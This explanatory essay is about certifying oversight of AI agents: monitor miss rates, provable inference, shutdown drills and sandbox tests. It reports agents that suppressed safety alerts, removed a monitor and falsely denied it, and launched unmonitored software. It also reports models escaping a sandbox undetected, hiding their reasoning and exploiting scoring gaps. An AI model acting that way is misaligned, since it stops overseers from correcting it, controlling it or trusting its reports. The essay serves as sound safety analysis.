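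A barrier that nobody has proved correct may have flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used AI to find new flaws in several programs that enforce security rules. One was the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run in the operating system's core. Another was Caliptra, a chip component that should reject unverified firmware but had a flaw that could let such firmware run.

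Better models find more such holes. In a test on 21 known bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found 15, without being told which rule each bug broke. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the newer models recalled most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024. But on the nine bugs that no model recalled, the number found rose from zero to five. An assessor who certifies a barrier because nobody has found a way through it should repeat the search whenever a more capable agent is put behind it.

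Even a proved barrier helps only while the developer uses it. After its permission system is approved, a developer could run the agent without it or run a different model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that partly addresses this problem by producing a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. An evaluator could use it to confirm that customers get the model she tested. However, Anthropic doesn't promise that the published paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

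FlashProve's computing overhead is about 72-fold, too much for everyday use. A customer could instead ask for proofs of a random 1 per cent of replies after receiving them, which would add roughly 70 per cent to the computing required. After 300 checks, she would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a provider that swapped the model in one reply in 100. But this would detect swaps after the fact instead of preventing them.

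### Two monitors with the same blind spot

Most of the ways an agent might misbehave have no exact definition, so the developer has to monitor for them. A certificate then depends on the share of violations that this monitoring catches, which an assessor can estimate by planting some.

A developer may add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. Suppose one AI model reads the agent's actions, another reads the reasoning that the agent writes down, and each misses 10 per cent of violations. Let *r* be the second monitor's miss rate on the violations that the first one missed. Then

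share that both miss = 0.10 × *r*

If the monitors fail independently, *r* is also 10 per cent, and only 1 per cent of violations get past both. If they fail on the same cases, *r* is 100 per cent and 10 per cent get past both, so the second monitor adds nothing. With 1,000 attempted violations a year, 10 would go undetected in the first case and 100 in the second. Fewer than 1 per cent could get past both if the second monitor were especially good at catching the violations that the first one misses.

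An assessor therefore can't tell from two separate catch rates of 90 per cent how well the monitors work together. She has to show both monitors the same planted violations and count the ones that both miss. If she plants 200, the first monitor should miss about 20. If the second misses 8 of those 20, *r* is 40 per cent and about 4 per cent of violations get past both. Because 20 cases is a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *r* runs from about 19 to 64 per cent, so the share that gets past both could be anywhere from about 2 to 6 per cent.

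Shared failures seem especially likely when the monitor is a copy of the agent, because a model that doesn't recognise its own action as a violation may not recognise it in another copy's work either. Combining different kinds of check probably helps. For example, a model could read the agent's reasoning while a simple program measures how much data leaves the network, since a plausible excuse that might persuade the model wouldn't affect the program's measurement.

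### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The agent also must not be able to disable or interfere with its monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two incidents from early October 2026, both during routine coding work inside the company. One agent interpreted an instruction not to send messages as also covering safety notifications, and suppressed them. The other removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then wrongly said that it hadn't.

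Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that in the first incident the monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert. An assessor who measured only the catch rate would have missed this failure, even though nobody would have known to step in.

OpenAI already required an automated reviewer for all internal use of its coding tool and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. A certificate that this safeguard existed would have been accurate but not very useful, because nothing stopped either run automatically. Neither incident got the highest severity rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately. OpenAI did find both incidents and disclosed them within three weeks. It had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched other software with monitoring switched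 off.

OpenAI doesn't yet know why the agents did this. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), it says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but it is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The cause matters for certification because an agent that misreads its instructions will disable a monitor now and then, mostly when nothing else is wrong, while one that tends to evade monitoring might do it just when it is breaking another rule, which the monitor would then miss.

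OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of agent work, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement. If the plan succeeds, agents will be unable to work without approved monitoring. An assessor could check the shutdown mechanism much as she would check the file server, but she would still have to measure how much the monitor misses.

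### The UK institute's findings

A monitor that agents can't tamper with may still miss more as agents improve. UK AISI tested this by asking models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but didn't read their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in the sandbox with the weakest defences, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for models tested earlier. The newest model tested, which AISI identified only by a code name, did so in 32 per cent.

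The 45 per cent leaves out runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of the total. Across all runs, it got out undetected about 16 per cent of the time:

0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

A refusal is behaviour, so a certificate based only on the sandbox and the monitor couldn't count refusals and would have to use the higher figure. The higher figure still isn't the monitor's miss rate, because some of the remaining attempts may have failed without the monitor's help. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

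A monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning might catch more, but models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use without being told to.

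OpenAI expects this trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models reason without writing their reasoning down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give them more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor. The same research calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, so the company expects part of its own safety argument to weaken.

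AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### Shutting an agent down

A shutdown can limit harm that builds up slowly, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent. A developer can therefore require approval before any irreversible action. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 50 of them are irreversible. At two minutes each, one person could review those 50 in less than two hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take more than 300 hours. The approval step is a barrier, but it works only as well as the person reviewing the actions.

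An assessor can test a shutdown with a drill, which should cover the agent and everything it has started. Cutting off one of the OpenAI agents that launched unmonitored software wouldn't necessarily have stopped that software.

Somebody also has to notice the problem and be willing to stop the work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model for long-running tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after building new evaluations, adding monitoring of whole runs and giving users more control.

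AISI likewise paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most evaluation activity after it improved prevention by tightening internet access and detection by adding live monitoring. Both organisations found the gaps in their oversight through how agents behaved.

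### Whether sanctions deter agents

Sanctions on people work partly by deterrence, because an employee who sees a colleague punished for cheating may decide not to risk it. Revoking an AI agent's permissions stops that agent from using them, but an assessor would have to test whether it also deters other agents. The assessor could show one group of agents a teammate's cheat being accepted, show a second group the same cheat being punished, show a third group no cheat, and compare how often each group cheats afterwards.

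If agents that saw another agent cheat and get punished then cheated more often than agents that saw neither, they would have learned to cheat from the example, and the punishment wouldn't have deterred them enough to offset that. Hiding the cheating from them would then help more than letting them see it punished. Testing agents one at a time couldn't reveal this effect.

### The system inside the oversight

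The harm that gets through also depends on the agent, so a certificate that covered only the monitor would miss differences between agents. The start-up Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to measure how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

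Documents about a system can also leave out important facts. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assessed software for an art installation in which a film changes according to the emotion on a viewer's face. The EU AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk. The assessment used a detailed, mainly documentation-based questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and covered two of its six subjects, reliability and fairness.

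The software sorts faces into four emotions. The researchers rebuilt the original model and found that it was right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Further tests showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent. Its entropy, which is highest when a model gives every answer equal probability, was 1.38, and the maximum for four answers is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model was therefore close to a four-way tie on a typical face, which the accuracy figures hadn't revealed. The original data also had no record of people's age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked whether the software worked equally well across those groups.

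Autischer and colleagues then improved the model and its data. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent and confidence to 79 per cent, and the new version met their criteria. But if 79 per cent is the average over all its answers, the model has become overconfident. With the new data, they also found that accuracy was only 46 per cent for people aged 70 or over. They didn't try to fix this because they could find no more training data for that group and older people weren't the installation's main audience. A care home considering the software would need to know about the lower accuracy for older people.

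The system was small, and the researchers were assessing their own work. But a monitor for AI agents is also a classifier, so a single accuracy figure can be just as misleading. If one action in 100 breaks a rule, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99 per cent of the time.
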